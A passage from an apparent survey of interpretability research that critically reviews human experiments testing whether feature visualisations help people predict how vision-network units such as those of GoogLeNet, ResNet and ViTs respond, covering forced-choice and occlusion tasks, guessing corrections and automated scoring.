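Each trial shows two photographs, the *query images*, in the middle of the screen. One activates the unit strongly, and the other gives an activation near the bottom of the unit's range. The *reference images* on either side serve as the explanation. The nine on one side activate the unit strongly, and the nine on the other activate it very weakly or negatively. The participant decides which query image also activates the unit strongly, then clicks a number from 1 to 3 belonging to that image to indicate their confidence. There is no time limit, and the screen shows the right answer after each trial.

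Psychologists call this design a *two-alternative forced choice*. The participant has to pick one of two images, so guessing gives 50% correct.

Suppose the strong references show fur and snouts and the weak ones show plates of food. If the query images are a terrier and a bowl of soup, the terrier is the obvious answer. Participants don't need to know anything about neural networks to do this. The group told lay people that the strongly activating images were a computer program's "favorite images" and asked which of the two photographs would also be a favourite.

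The reference images are feature visualisations in the synthetic condition and photographs in the natural condition. The search that produces the visualisations raises the unit's activation for one set and lowers it for the other, with a term that rewards differences among the images within each set. The query images are photographs in both conditions, because people usually want to know how a network handles real inputs.

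### Two experiments on GoogLeNet

The units were channels of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). For each unit, the group ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by activation and took the natural images from the two ends of the ranking. They made the task as easy as they could to estimate the most that the pictures could help. Because of a minor programming error, the strongly activating query image ranked between 91st and 110th, still within the top 0.3%.

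In the first experiment, ten people who were familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units with synthetic references, with natural references and with no references. The second experiment had 23 participants, 10 experts and 13 lay people, and used 80 units. It varied the number of references and whether participants saw weakly activating ones. Different participants saw different photographs for the same unit, so one odd photograph couldn't decide a unit's score. Both experiments also included occasional trials in which one query image was a copy of a reference image. Participants missed only 2 of these 180 trials in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second, so they were paying attention.

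In the first experiment, people chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic references and 92 ± 2% with natural ones (ranges are two standard errors). Without references, they were close to chance. When they chose correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references than with synthetic ones, and were very confident much more often.

The second experiment repeated the comparison with 18 references and found 72 ± 4% for synthetic images and 91 ± 3% for natural ones. Borowski and colleagues call this a replication, and natural images did score higher again. But the gap almost doubled, from 10 to 19 points, entirely because the synthetic score fell. The paper doesn't explain the fall, which might come from the choice of units, since the two experiments shared only some of them and the standard errors reflect differences between participants but not between units. Whatever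 the cause, 82% is not a precise estimate of how useful synthetic images are, even for this one network.

Experts did no better than lay people (p = 0.44). With groups this small, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed, but the result gave later researchers some reason to recruit from the general public.

The averages also hide large differences between units. All ten participants in the first experiment were right about some units in both conditions, usually units whose references showed a clear part of an object or a clear shape. On the hardest unit with synthetic references, four of ten were right, but nine were right with natural references. On another unit, participants did better with synthetic references, so natural exemplars are not always the better choice. The group was also surprised by how often participants found the right answer, and could not identify the reasons.

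### Allowing for guesses

A score of 82% sounds high partly because guessing already gives 50%. Borowski and colleagues don't correct for this, but a rough correction is easy to work out from their figures. Suppose that on a share $k$ of trials people know the answer, and on the rest they guess and are right half the time. The proportion correct is then

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2p - 1$$

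For synthetic references, $k = 2 \times 0.82 - 1 = 0.64$, and for natural ones, $k = 2 \times 0.92 - 1 = 0.84$. The last two columns of the table show the results of this calculation for the published scores.

| Experiment and references | Synthetic, % correct | Natural, % correct | Synthetic, % known | Natural, % known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: nine strong, nine weak | 82 ± 4 | 92 ± 2 | 64 | 84 |
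| Second: nine strong, nine weak | 72 ± 4 | 91 ± 3 | 44 | 82 |
| Second: one strong | 65 ± 5 | 73 ± 4 | 30 | 46 |

The paper's abstract gives 65% accuracy for people who saw a single feature visualisation, while its results section gives 64%. The lower figure would mean that they knew the answer, rather than guessed it, in 28% of trials. With either figure, the share is less than a third.

The correction assumes that people either know the answer or have no idea. But they often have a hunch that might be right 70% of the time, and a misleading picture can make them confidently wrong. For the unit that only four of ten people got right, the formula gives an impossible share of −20%. The low score could be due to bad luck or to a picture that led people to the wrong photograph. The correction is therefore more useful for averages over many units than for a single unit.

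People might also get some answers right without the explanation. The *benefit* of an explanation is the accuracy with it minus the accuracy without it:

$$B = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}$$

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the same quantity "explanation utility" and recommend that every such study include a condition with no explanation. If participants in the first experiment scored exactly 50% without references, synthetic references raised the score by 32 percentage points and natural ones by 42.

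Having no explanation is a weak baseline, though. Anyone who has the network and a set of photographs can easily find natural exemplars, so for them it makes more sense to subtract the score for natural references, which gives the synthetic pictures a benefit of −10 points. The positive figure is more relevant to someone who has the network but no suitable photographs.

### The same task on nine networks

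GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and researchers developed the Fourier method largely on that network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task on nine networks to see whether larger models and datasets make units easier to understand. There was some reason to expect this, because a larger network has more units, so there is less need for one unit to respond to several unrelated things.

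Seven of the networks were convolutional: GoogLeNet, DenseNet-201, WideResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and three versions of ResNet-50. One ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet in the usual way, one was trained adversarially, and one was trained with CLIP to match 400 million images to their captions. The other two networks were vision transformers, one trained on ImageNet and one with CLIP. The networks ranged in size from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters.

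More than 1,900 people recruited online gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. The group published the responses, along with the images participants saw, as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability. The results are based only on the roughly 76,000 responses that passed all the quality checks.

With natural references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. People scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, although most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Synthetic references gave lower scores than natural ones for every network where the group tested both. The group didn't test synthetic references on the transformers because it found no method of visualising transformer units that it could justify. The existing method added so much noise to the image that it amounted to a random search.

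With synthetic references, people did significantly better on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on any other network except GoogLeNet. This fits the idea that adversarial training leaves fewer directions in which a search can raise activation without producing a recognisable image. Natural references were still far more helpful than synthetic ones for this network.

People's scores with natural and synthetic references were only moderately correlated across units, and only in a few networks, so good natural exemplars don't guarantee that a unit's visualisation is informative. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy with synthetic references. People were generally right more often when they felt sure with natural references, but this was true for at most two networks with synthetic ones.

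The synthetic pictures may have done poorly partly because of how the group made them. For each unit, they set the term that rewards variety as high as they could while the pictures still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. This treats all networks alike, but the term can also add the unrelated details that Olah and colleagues warned about. Both human studies also used variants of the 2017 method, so they don't show how MACO or VITAL would do in the same task.

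### How the tester's choices change the score

Both studies took their main query images from the extremes of a unit's activations. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues also tried less extreme ones on two versions of ResNet-50. With query images from around the 99th percentile and the corresponding low end, accuracy fell sharply with natural references and fell close to chance with synthetic ones. Accuracy with natural references fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The group did not test synthetic references at these levels because the scores were already so low.

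An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do. The synthetic pictures therefore seem to help people recognise the rare photographs at the very top of the range but help little with the rest. This is a serious problem for the claim that the pictures are faithful, since most of the unit's normal inputs are lower in the range.

The harder task may be unfair, because a unit could respond to one thing at the top of its range and to another below it. To check this, the group plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units. Each distribution had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of strong activations. They conclude that the easier and harder query images probably involve the same kind of behaviour. But a unit that responds most to cats and somewhat less to cars could also have a smooth distribution if both kinds of photograph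 vary enough. If such mixed responses do explain the low scores, the reference images have failed to cover part of what the unit responds to, which is also a fault in an explanation.

Somebody who only wants to find the photographs that activate a unit most can reasonably test with extreme query images. For most other uses, a tester should include query images at several activation levels and report the results for each level separately. The images being compared should not have very similar activations, because people can hardly be expected to predict a negligible difference.

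Going from one strong reference to nine strong and nine weak ones raised accuracy in the second experiment on GoogLeNet from 73% to 91% for natural images, but only from 65% to 72% for synthetic ones. Photographs of different scenes differ in most respects, so whatever nine of them have in common stands out. Synthetic images of one unit vary less in incidental content, which may be why extra ones help less. Publications often print a single feature visualisation for each unit, so 65% is a more relevant score for their readers than 82%.

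Critics had suspected that published visualisations look informative because researchers choose the best ones. The first experiment on GoogLeNet therefore included nine units picked for being easy to interpret, mostly from a selection by Olah and colleagues, and 36 picked at random. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant for synthetic references (p = 0.18) or natural ones (p = 0.59). It was significant when Borowski and colleagues combined the two conditions (p = 0.035). They conclude that hand-picking has at most a small effect.

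This is mildly reassuring about the published pictures, but nine units are very few. All nine also came from the same branch of the four parallel branches in each block of the network, whereas the random units came from all four, so the comparison can't separate the effect of hand-picking from that of the branch. Hand-picking can't explain the whole drop from 82% to 72% between the experiments. Even if people had been right every time about the nine hand-picked units, they would have needed to be right 77.5% of the time about the others to average 82%, which is still above 72%.

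Researchers who select units at random must still decide how much weight to give each layer. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, because the later layers of convolutional networks usually have more units. Their averages therefore give each layer roughly equal weight. An average over all units would depend more on the later layers, and could give a different result if the task is harder for some layers than others.

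Participants can sometimes choose correctly by elimination, without knowing what the unit detects. If the weakly activating reference images all show corn and one query image shows corn, they can pick the other one. After the first experiment on GoogLeNet, a few participants said they had used this strategy.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much people rely on the strongly activating references. In trials with natural references for two of the 2023 networks, they replaced the strong references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit, and kept the weak references. People should have been right half the time if they relied only on the strong references, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32.

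The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. After subtracting the new baselines, Colin and colleagues put the benefit at 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for the transformer, which reverses their order. The reversal depends on how one makes the correction. ResNet-50 had less room to improve, because people already got 60% right. One can allow for this by dividing the benefit by the distance from the baseline to 100%, which extends the guessing correction to any baseline $b$:

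$$k = \frac{p - b}{1 - b}$$

By this calculation, which is not in the paper, for both networks the strong references helped people answer correctly in about 57% of the trials they would otherwise have got wrong. The safest conclusion is that neither raw scores nor differences of a few points can rank networks.

Elimination is a legitimate strategy, because weak references are part of the explanation and contain information about the unit. But to find out what a picture of the unit's maximum contributes, researchers should compare trials with and without it and keep everything else the same.

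As with the planted triggers, testing more people doesn't make up for having too few units. The first experiment on GoogLeNet collected ten answers per unit in each condition. If people would be right about a unit 80% of the time in the long run, ten answers estimate that rate with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. With the 30 answers per unit of the 2023 study, the standard error is about 7 points.

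Before the main experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues decided that a difference of ten points between two networks would matter in practice and calculated that they needed about 86 units per network to detect it reliably. They chose 84, with 63 participants each judging 40 of them. When Colin and colleagues planned their own study, they found that testing more units stabilised a network's average more than collecting more answers per unit did. Somebody who wants to judge a single picture instead needs many answers about one unit, preferably with many different pairs of query images.

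Careless answers pull every score towards 50%. If a fifth of participants had clicked at random, a true score of 82% would have come out as about 76%. Carelessness is a real concern in online studies. The 2023 study rejected over 40% of the responses it collected, although some were rejected only because the person had taken part more than once.

### Do natural references have an unfair advantage?

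Natural reference images and query images are both photographs, so a participant could pick the query image that looks more like the references without understanding anything about the unit. This is harder with synthetic references, which don't look like photographs.

Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to help people understand how units behave on natural inputs, so a fair test has to use natural query images. They add that if a synthetic image showed more precisely what a unit responds to, as supporters of the technique claim, it should help people predict the unit's response to photographs.

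The reply is convincing for anyone deciding which kind of image to use. If exemplars lead to better predictions about photographs, it doesn't matter much to that person that they do so by resembling the photographs. The reply is less convincing as an argument that the synthetic pictures are unfaithful. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers, whose exemplars would probably all show birds. A participant might wrongly decide that the unit detects beaks, or birds against a blue sky, and still correctly choose a photograph of a bird over one of a truck. A picture of only feathers would show the cause more accurately, but a participant who saw it would have to recognise the texture and notice it on a small bird in a large photograph, so the participant with the wrong theory could easily score higher.

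To separate the two explanations, a tester could choose query images that show only one of two features that usually occur together. For the feather unit, the tester might show a hat covered in feathers and a plucked chicken. Someone who had only matched birds with birds would pick the chicken. The tester would first have to measure the unit's activation on both photographs, since the unit might respond to the bird's shape after all. The tester could also check whether people know which part of an image matters by hiding part of it and asking them to predict the effect.

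The objection that exemplars have an unfair advantage only affects the comparison between the two kinds of reference. Such an advantage can't explain why people's scores with synthetic pictures fell close to chance when the query images became slightly less extreme.

In the 2020 experiments, the synthetic reference images almost always activated the unit about ten times as strongly as the reference photographs did. When the group stopped the search once an image reached the photographs' activation level, the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. A possible reason for the weaker predictions is that the clear parts of the synthetic images may develop only at activations that photographs never reach. This is a guess, because the experiments did not test people with the less activating images.

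### Replacing the participants with a model

Human experiments are expensive. The 2023 study cost around $12,000 in payments and fees. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would require more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

A model of human vision can do the task in place of people, which reduces the cost. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) uses LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look to people. A simple rule compares the query images with the references using LPIPS and picks one of the query images. This predicted human judgements reasonably well for the first two groups of layers in a ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance). It did less well for deeper layers, where the photographs that activate a unit may show the same kind of object without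 looking alike.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a newer similarity measure called DreamSim. Their *Machine Interpretability Score* is based on how well a fixed decision rule performs given only these similarities, averaged over many trials for the same unit. The score correlates well with the human results, and they checked it in a new experiment with people. They then applied it to more than 70 million units from 835 networks, far more than anyone could test with participants. According to Colin and colleagues, the differences between networks in that analysis came mainly from a minority of units that were very hard to interpret.

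The success of this score is also relevant to the objection about resemblance. DreamSim only measures how alike two images are, so if it predicts which units people find easy, people may also be doing much of the task by matching images. The correlation doesn't prove this, because units with consistent exemplars should be easier both to match and to understand.

A high score for a unit's natural exemplars is not direct evidence about its synthetic picture, because human scores for the two were only partly correlated in 2023. Anyone scoring synthetic references automatically should first check that the score predicts human answers for those references. The 2023 dataset contains the images and responses needed for this check.

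Other automatic measures drop the query images. *AutoPsych* uses DreamSim or LPIPS in an odd-one-out task to measure how similar a unit's strongly activating inputs are. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) includes a measure of how clearly a concept's examples share a theme, and compares it with human judgements. Both can find units whose examples have little in common, which helps in deciding where to be sceptical, but neither tests whether a feature visualisation is faithful.

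### Foundation models in 2026

In their main study, Colin and colleagues abandoned the forced choice because of the problem with elimination. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each of six vision transformers, and tested these features instead of individual neurons. Two of the models had learned to classify labelled images. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images for use in many different tasks. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

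In one task, participants saw an explanation of a feature and then a new photograph, and clicked where they thought the feature was active. The group compared each click with a heatmap of the feature's activity. If $p$ is the share of the heatmap's values that are no higher than the value at the click, and $p_\mu$ is the same share for the heatmap's average value, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{2} + \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{2(1 - p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

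A click on a point of average activity therefore scores 0.5, and a click on the most active point scores 1. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks average 0.5 only if half the heatmap lies below its average value. If a feature is active in only one small area, most of the heatmap lies below the average, so random clicks average less than 0.5.

In the other task, participants described the feature in their own words. The group used CLIP to measure how well each description matched the feature's natural exemplars, and a text model to measure how closely participants' descriptions agreed with each other.

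| Model | Training | Locating the feature (median, %) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Foundation model | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation model | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Foundation model | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation model | 71.0 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the classifier of comparable size, and the descriptions gave a similar result. People did better on models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas. Accuracy on standard tasks didn't predict the scores, which agrees with the 2023 finding that better classifiers are not easier to interpret. However, six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Confidence was again misleading, as people were most confident about DINOv2 but worst at locating its features.

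These results don't show how much feature visualisations help. Each explanation combined a synthetic MACO picture with nine natural exemplars and nine heatmaps showing where the feature was active in them. The locating task used a natural photograph, and the descriptions were scored on how well they matched crops of natural exemplars. Participants could have ignored the synthetic picture and done just as well. Leaving it out for a random half of the participants would have measured its benefit.

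## Asking people what happens when part of an image is hidden

Supporters of feature visualisation often claim that it shows what causes a neuron to activate. *Feature Visualization* contrasts synthetic images with natural exemplars, which also show things that merely accompany the cause.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) put the claim more strongly in *Zoom In*. They argued that visualising a GoogLeNet unit that responds to curves "establishes a causal link" because the search added everything in the image to make the unit fire more. They repeat the argument in *Curve Detectors*, noting that running a unit in reverse produces a curve.

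The argument holds for the image as a whole. *What is Missing?* (2026), a paper about units that respond to the absence of something, treats a feature visualisation as an intervention, $do(x := \tilde{x})$, which sets the entire input $x$ to the synthetic image $\tilde{x}$. The unit responds strongly, but this doesn't show which parts of $\tilde{x}$ matter, or whether the same features drive the unit in a photograph. For the curve units, Olah and colleagues had other evidence, including the units' responses to artificial curves and an analysis of the weights.

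Someone who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict how the response will change when that cause is removed. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether synthetic images help people make this prediction.

### One photograph with a patch covered in two places

Each trial starts from one of the photographs that activate a unit most, out of about 600,000 ImageNet training images. The researchers made two copies and covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels in each, about a sixth of the image, with the average colour of the pixels underneath. They put the square where it lowered the unit's activation most in one copy, and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants saw the original photograph and both copies, and had to choose which copy a machine would "favour",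 meaning the one that activates the unit more.

Suppose the unit responds to dogs' heads and the photograph shows a dog on a beach. One square might cover the head and the other some sand. The right answer is the copy with the sand covered, because the head is still visible.

This is again a two-alternative forced choice, but unlike in the earlier task, both query images come from the same photograph, so people can't succeed by picking the scene that looks more like the references. All the references now activate the unit strongly, so people also can't use weakly activating ones to eliminate an option.

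The units were 18 channels of GoogLeNet, two from each of nine layers, chosen at random within two of the network's branches. Participants in four of the five conditions saw nine reference images:

- The *synthetic* references were feature visualisations made with the 2017 Fourier method, including the term that rewards variety.
- The *natural* references were the photographs that activate the unit most, apart from those used as query images.
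- The *mixed* references were five natural images and four synthetic ones.
- The *blurred* references were the natural ones with everything blurred except one square, which the group placed where it kept the activation highest.

In the fifth condition, people saw no references and had to answer from the query images alone.

The group collected answers from 50 crowdworkers in each condition, and each person took part in only one condition. Each person judged all 18 units without feedback. There were ten sets of photographs, and five people in each condition saw each set.

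The group set five exclusion rules before collecting the data. Participants had to get all four trials in a practice block right within five attempts, answer at least two of three deliberately easy trials correctly, and choose each side of the screen at least once. They also had to spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions and between 90 and 900 seconds on the whole experiment. The group replaced anyone who broke a rule.

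People without references had shorter minimum times and didn't need a perfect practice block, since their practice trials had no obvious answer. This difference might slightly favour the references, because the practice rule excluded people who couldn't use them and had no equivalent in the condition without references.

As a further check, the two lead authors answered every trial in every condition. They had designed the task and saw the same photographs repeatedly, yet they scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers, so careless participants can't explain much of the result.

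### How much the references added

| Basis for the answer | % correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 |
| Crowdworkers, no references | 60 ± 3 |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63 ± 1 |
| Rule: cover the less varied area | 63 |
| Crowdworkers, natural, mixed or blurred references | 66 to 67 |
| Crowdworkers, synthetic references | 67 ± 4 |

The ranges for crowdworkers are two standard errors. The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic references and its results section gives 67%, but the difference doesn't affect any conclusion. People did significantly better with each kind of reference than with none, but their performance did not differ significantly between the kinds.

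People who saw the synthetic images scored 67%, while people who had never seen a picture of the unit scored 60%, so the images added about 7 points. Comparing the 67% only with the 50% expected from guessing would overstate how much the images helped people understand what drives the units. If the two scores are independent, the uncertainty in the 7-point difference is about 5 points either way, so the benefit is probably real but could be as small as 2 points.

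People can do better than chance without seeing references because GoogLeNet learned to recognise objects, and many of its units respond to some part of an object. A participant who assumes that a unit responds to the dog and not the sand will often be right.

The group tested this explanation by checking how well simple rules would do. For the object rule, three of the authors marked which square covered more of the main object in each photograph. They often couldn't tell, and the group replaced their answers with random choices for 58 of the 180 trials. The rule was still right 63% of the time on average. Using the three authors' majority vote raised this to 70%, higher than the score with any kind of reference. But a majority vote has an advantage over a single participant, so 63% is the fairer comparison. Another rule, which used no human judgement, measured how much the pixels under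 each square varied and chose the copy whose square covered the more uniform area, such as a patch of blue sky. It also scored 63%.

These rules contain no information about the unit being tested. A participant could get most of the headline score by looking for the main object, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that the participant understood the synthetic images.

The comparison with photographs most directly tests the claim that synthetic images isolate causes and photographs don't. If that were true, people should have predicted the effect of covering a cause better with synthetic images, but they didn't. The study can't rule out a small advantage for synthetic images, of up to about 5 points.

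Natural references also no longer had the large advantage they had in the earlier task. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated that task with 260 crowdworkers, participants were correct 84 ± 3% of the time with natural references and 65 ± 3% with synthetic ones, so crowdworkers' answers can reveal a large difference between the two kinds of reference. This large difference disappears when both query images come from one photograph, which supports the suspicion that people in the earlier task partly succeeded by matching similar scenes. However, the two experiments also differ in other ways, including the weakly activating references, so comparing them doesn't cleanly test that explanation.

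The blurred references make the low scores harder to interpret. In each one, only the part of the photograph that matters most to the unit is sharp, which nearly shows people the cause, yet they did no better with these than with ordinary photographs. Perhaps they couldn't tell what the nine sharp squares had in common, or couldn't find it in the query image. Even a perfectly faithful synthetic image might not have raised scores much on these trials. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the synthetic images give people no special insight into causes, but weaker evidence that the images are wrong.

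### Differences between units, photographs and people

Accuracy varied between units, but for a given unit it was usually similar whichever kind of reference people saw. Most people answered correctly for one channel in the eighth layer, which seems to respond to yellow and black together. For many other units, accuracy was close to or just above chance, and for a channel in the second layer it was clearly below chance. Accuracy also varied between sets of photographs for the same unit, but only five people saw each set in each condition, so much of that variation could be chance.

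Some trials were hard because the two squares had nearly the same effect. The group measured this with the relative activation difference

$$d = \frac{a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}}}{a_{\text{original}}}$$

where $a_{\text{high}}$ and $a_{\text{low}}$ are the unit's activations for the two altered copies and $a_{\text{original}}$ is its activation for the whole photograph. If the activations are 9 and 3 and the original is 10, then $d$ is 0.6. If they are 9 and 8, it is only 0.1, and somebody could understand the unit well and still choose the wrong copy. Although all the photographs activated their units strongly, $d$ varied widely. People tended to do better when it was larger, especially in one of the two branches.

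The group also examined whether people made the same choices as each other, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of trials on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The averages went no higher than 0.40, so people agreed to some extent but often judged the same trial differently. People who saw synthetic references agreed with one another less than people who saw unaltered photographs. If the synthetic images showed the cause precisely, people who studied the same images would probably reach the same answers more often.

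Among the simple rules, participants' choices agreed most with one based on a model that predicts where people look in an image. This rule chooses the copy whose square covers the less eye-catching area. Participants' choices agreed with this rule more than with each other, so many of them may have depended more on the photograph than on the references.

### What a sharper intervention would look like

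All of these results come from one network, one visualisation method and one size of square. A square that covers a sixth of the image is too large to separate a dog's eyes from its snout and too small to remove a texture that fills the photograph. If a unit responds to fur and the dog takes up the whole image, either square leaves plenty of fur visible, and the activation may hardly change. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape limit how precisely the square can cover whatever causes the activation.

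Flat squares are also unusual in photographs, so a network might respond to the square itself. The group checked this by comparing the network's five most likely classes before and after covering part of the image with a square, and reported agreement for 97.8% of the images. This suggests that the square had little effect on the network's overall output, but an intermediate unit could still react to the square's edges without changing the final classes much.

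Image-editing models now allow a more precise intervention. *LINE* (2026), which describes units in words, tests a description by having a generative model remove only the named object from an image, then comparing the unit's activation before and after. For a ResNet50 unit described as responding to barometers, altering or removing the barometer lowered the activation. The editing sometimes fails to remove the object or adds artefacts, and then it's unclear whether the description or the edit was at fault. An experimenter could check for artefacts by having the model erase and redraw the same object. If the activation falls even though the object is back, the editing itself has affected the unit.

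This test uses words and involves no participants, but someone could adapt it to synthetic images. Participants would see two copies of a photograph, each missing a different object of similar size and prominence, and would use the synthetic image to decide which copy still activates the unit. The 2021 instructions contain a similar example. The group chose a unit whose visualisations show bird-like shapes, found a photograph with a bird, a dog and water, and covered the bird in one copy and the dog in the other. Participants could not reliably choose the right copy without knowing something about the unit.

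To ensure the main trials have this property, the experimenter could first show many pairs to people without references and keep only the pairs on which they score about 50%. A new group without references should then judge the chosen pairs, because the first group will have scored low on some of them by luck. The experimenter should also leave out pairs with very similar activations.

### MACO's human study

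Fel and colleagues used a version of the 2021 task to test MACO, their method, which fixes the strength of each frequency in the image. They recruited 191 people online in September 2023 and assigned each to one of four conditions: MACO pictures with the transparency mask, MACO pictures without it, pictures made with the 2017 Fourier method, or no pictures. Each participant judged 19 output units in each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer), for a total of 57 trials. The units stood for ImageNet classes such as peacock, broccoli and cowboy boot.

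The group first ran a pilot with 42 people, using the original rule for placing the squares. People who saw no reference pictures were right in 83% of trials, because one of the squares often covered only background. The same rule had given 60% for the intermediate units of GoogLeNet. Output units correspond to whole objects that people notice anyway, so the score without reference pictures for one set of units can't serve as the baseline for another.

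For the main study, Fel and colleagues kept the square that lowered the activation most but moved the other one to cover either an object of another class or a different part of the same object. This is a clear improvement, because people can no longer find the answer so easily by looking for the main object.

They analysed the results as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. A difference in log-odds therefore corresponds to multiplying the odds, as the last column shows.

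| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with mask, against no pictures | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| MACO without mask, against no pictures | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| MACO with mask, against Fourier | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| MACO without mask, against Fourier | 0.66 | 1.9 |

All four differences are statistically significant. If people without pictures had been right 60% of the time, for example, the table would imply about 75% for MACO with the mask and 79% without it. The two MACO conditions did not differ significantly, so the mask, which is meant to hide unimportant areas, had no demonstrated benefit.

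People did not score significantly better with the Fourier pictures than with no pictures. The difference between the two rows in the table is 0.26 in log-odds, which would raise a score of 60% to about 66%. In the 2021 study, the same method raised the score from 60% to 67%, a difference of 0.30. The estimates come from different kinds of analysis, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that both studies found about the same small benefit, although it was statistically significant only in the 2021 study. Fel and colleagues go too far in concluding that the Fourier method doesn't help people.

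People found the vision transformer harder to predict than the two convolutional networks. But the analysis assumes that the difference between networks is the same with and without pictures, so it doesn't show that the transformer's pictures were worse. A statistical model that let the benefit of the pictures differ between networks fitted almost as well. The study therefore shows that MACO helps on average over the three networks, but not how much it helps on each.

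The group also excluded 17 people for scoring significantly below chance. If all 191 had guessed, only about ten would have scored that low, so some of the 17 were probably following a wrong rule. They may have misunderstood the question, or the pictures may have misled them. If the pictures misled them, excluding these people would make the pictures look better than they were.

The 2021 finding concerned the Fourier method, and the two studies broadly agree about that method, so MACO's result doesn't overturn it. But MACO's success shows that a different prior can produce more helpful pictures, so the 2021 scores don't apply to every kind of feature visualisation.

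The new study also had no natural references, so it can't show whether MACO's pictures reveal causes better than photographs do. It used output units, which make the task easier to solve by recognition. Someone who recognises broccoli in the picture can choose the copy of the photograph in which the broccoli is visible. The words "broccoli unit" might help just as much, and anyone who uses the network already has them. Adding a condition that showed only the class name would measure what the picture adds. Intermediate units have no such names, and Fel and colleagues didn't test whether MACO helps people with those units.

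### VITAL's second study

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) includes the MACO study again, without new data. The closest to a replication is a second user study by Görgün and colleagues in 2025, separate from their ratings and naming tests. They followed the same protocol with 42 participants, using four output units and nine intermediate units chosen at random from ResNet50. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 3, which the table gives in brackets.

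| Method | Output units, % correct | Intermediate units, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100 (2.81) | 95.2 (2.43) |
| DeepInversion | 100 (2.62) | – |
| MACO | 92.9 (2.51) | 88.9 (2.14) |
| Fourier | 90.5 (2.45) | 87.3 (2.05) |

VITAL did best or joint best in both parts, and people were also most confident with its pictures. The study is useful because it tests MACO and VITAL on intermediate units, which the MACO study left out. But the differences are based on few answers. The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for the output units and 126 for the intermediate ones. If those counts are right, people made 6 mistakes with VITAL's pictures of intermediate units and 14 with MACO's. That would be borderline evidence of a difference even if every answer were independent, and answers from the same person or about the same unit are not independent.

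The scores are also suspiciously high. The Fourier method reached 87% on intermediate units, compared with 67% in 2021. ResNet50's units might be easier to understand than GoogLeNet's, or the trials may have been easy. Görgün and colleagues don't report testing anyone without the pictures, but people in Fel and colleagues' pilot scored 83% without them. If the two sets of trials were similar, the pictures added very little.

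A condition in which people saw the natural crops VITAL works from would be especially informative. If they did just as well with the crops, turning the crops into a synthetic image would have no benefit for this task.

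## Comparing how the network processes the picture and natural images

The experiments with people show how much a synthetic picture helps them, but not why it often helps so little. One possible reason is that the picture and photographs activate the unit through different paths in the network. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to check this without participants. They suggest that their result may explain why people predict activations better from natural exemplars than from feature visualisations.

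### Why the route matters

The cat unit in a classifier's last layer takes its input from earlier units, some of which may respond to paws or whiskers. Two photographs of cats should activate many of the same earlier units, because cats share these features. If a visualisation of the cat unit shows what makes the network recognise cats in photographs, it should activate many of those units too. If it activates the cat unit through mostly different units, we have little reason to think that what it shows helps the network recognise cats in photographs.

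The cat unit's own activation can't show whether the network processes the picture as it does natural images. For instance, *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports that an image synthesised for a model that predicts brain activity raised the predicted response of a face-selective brain area about four times as much as a portrait photograph did. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

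### How to run the check

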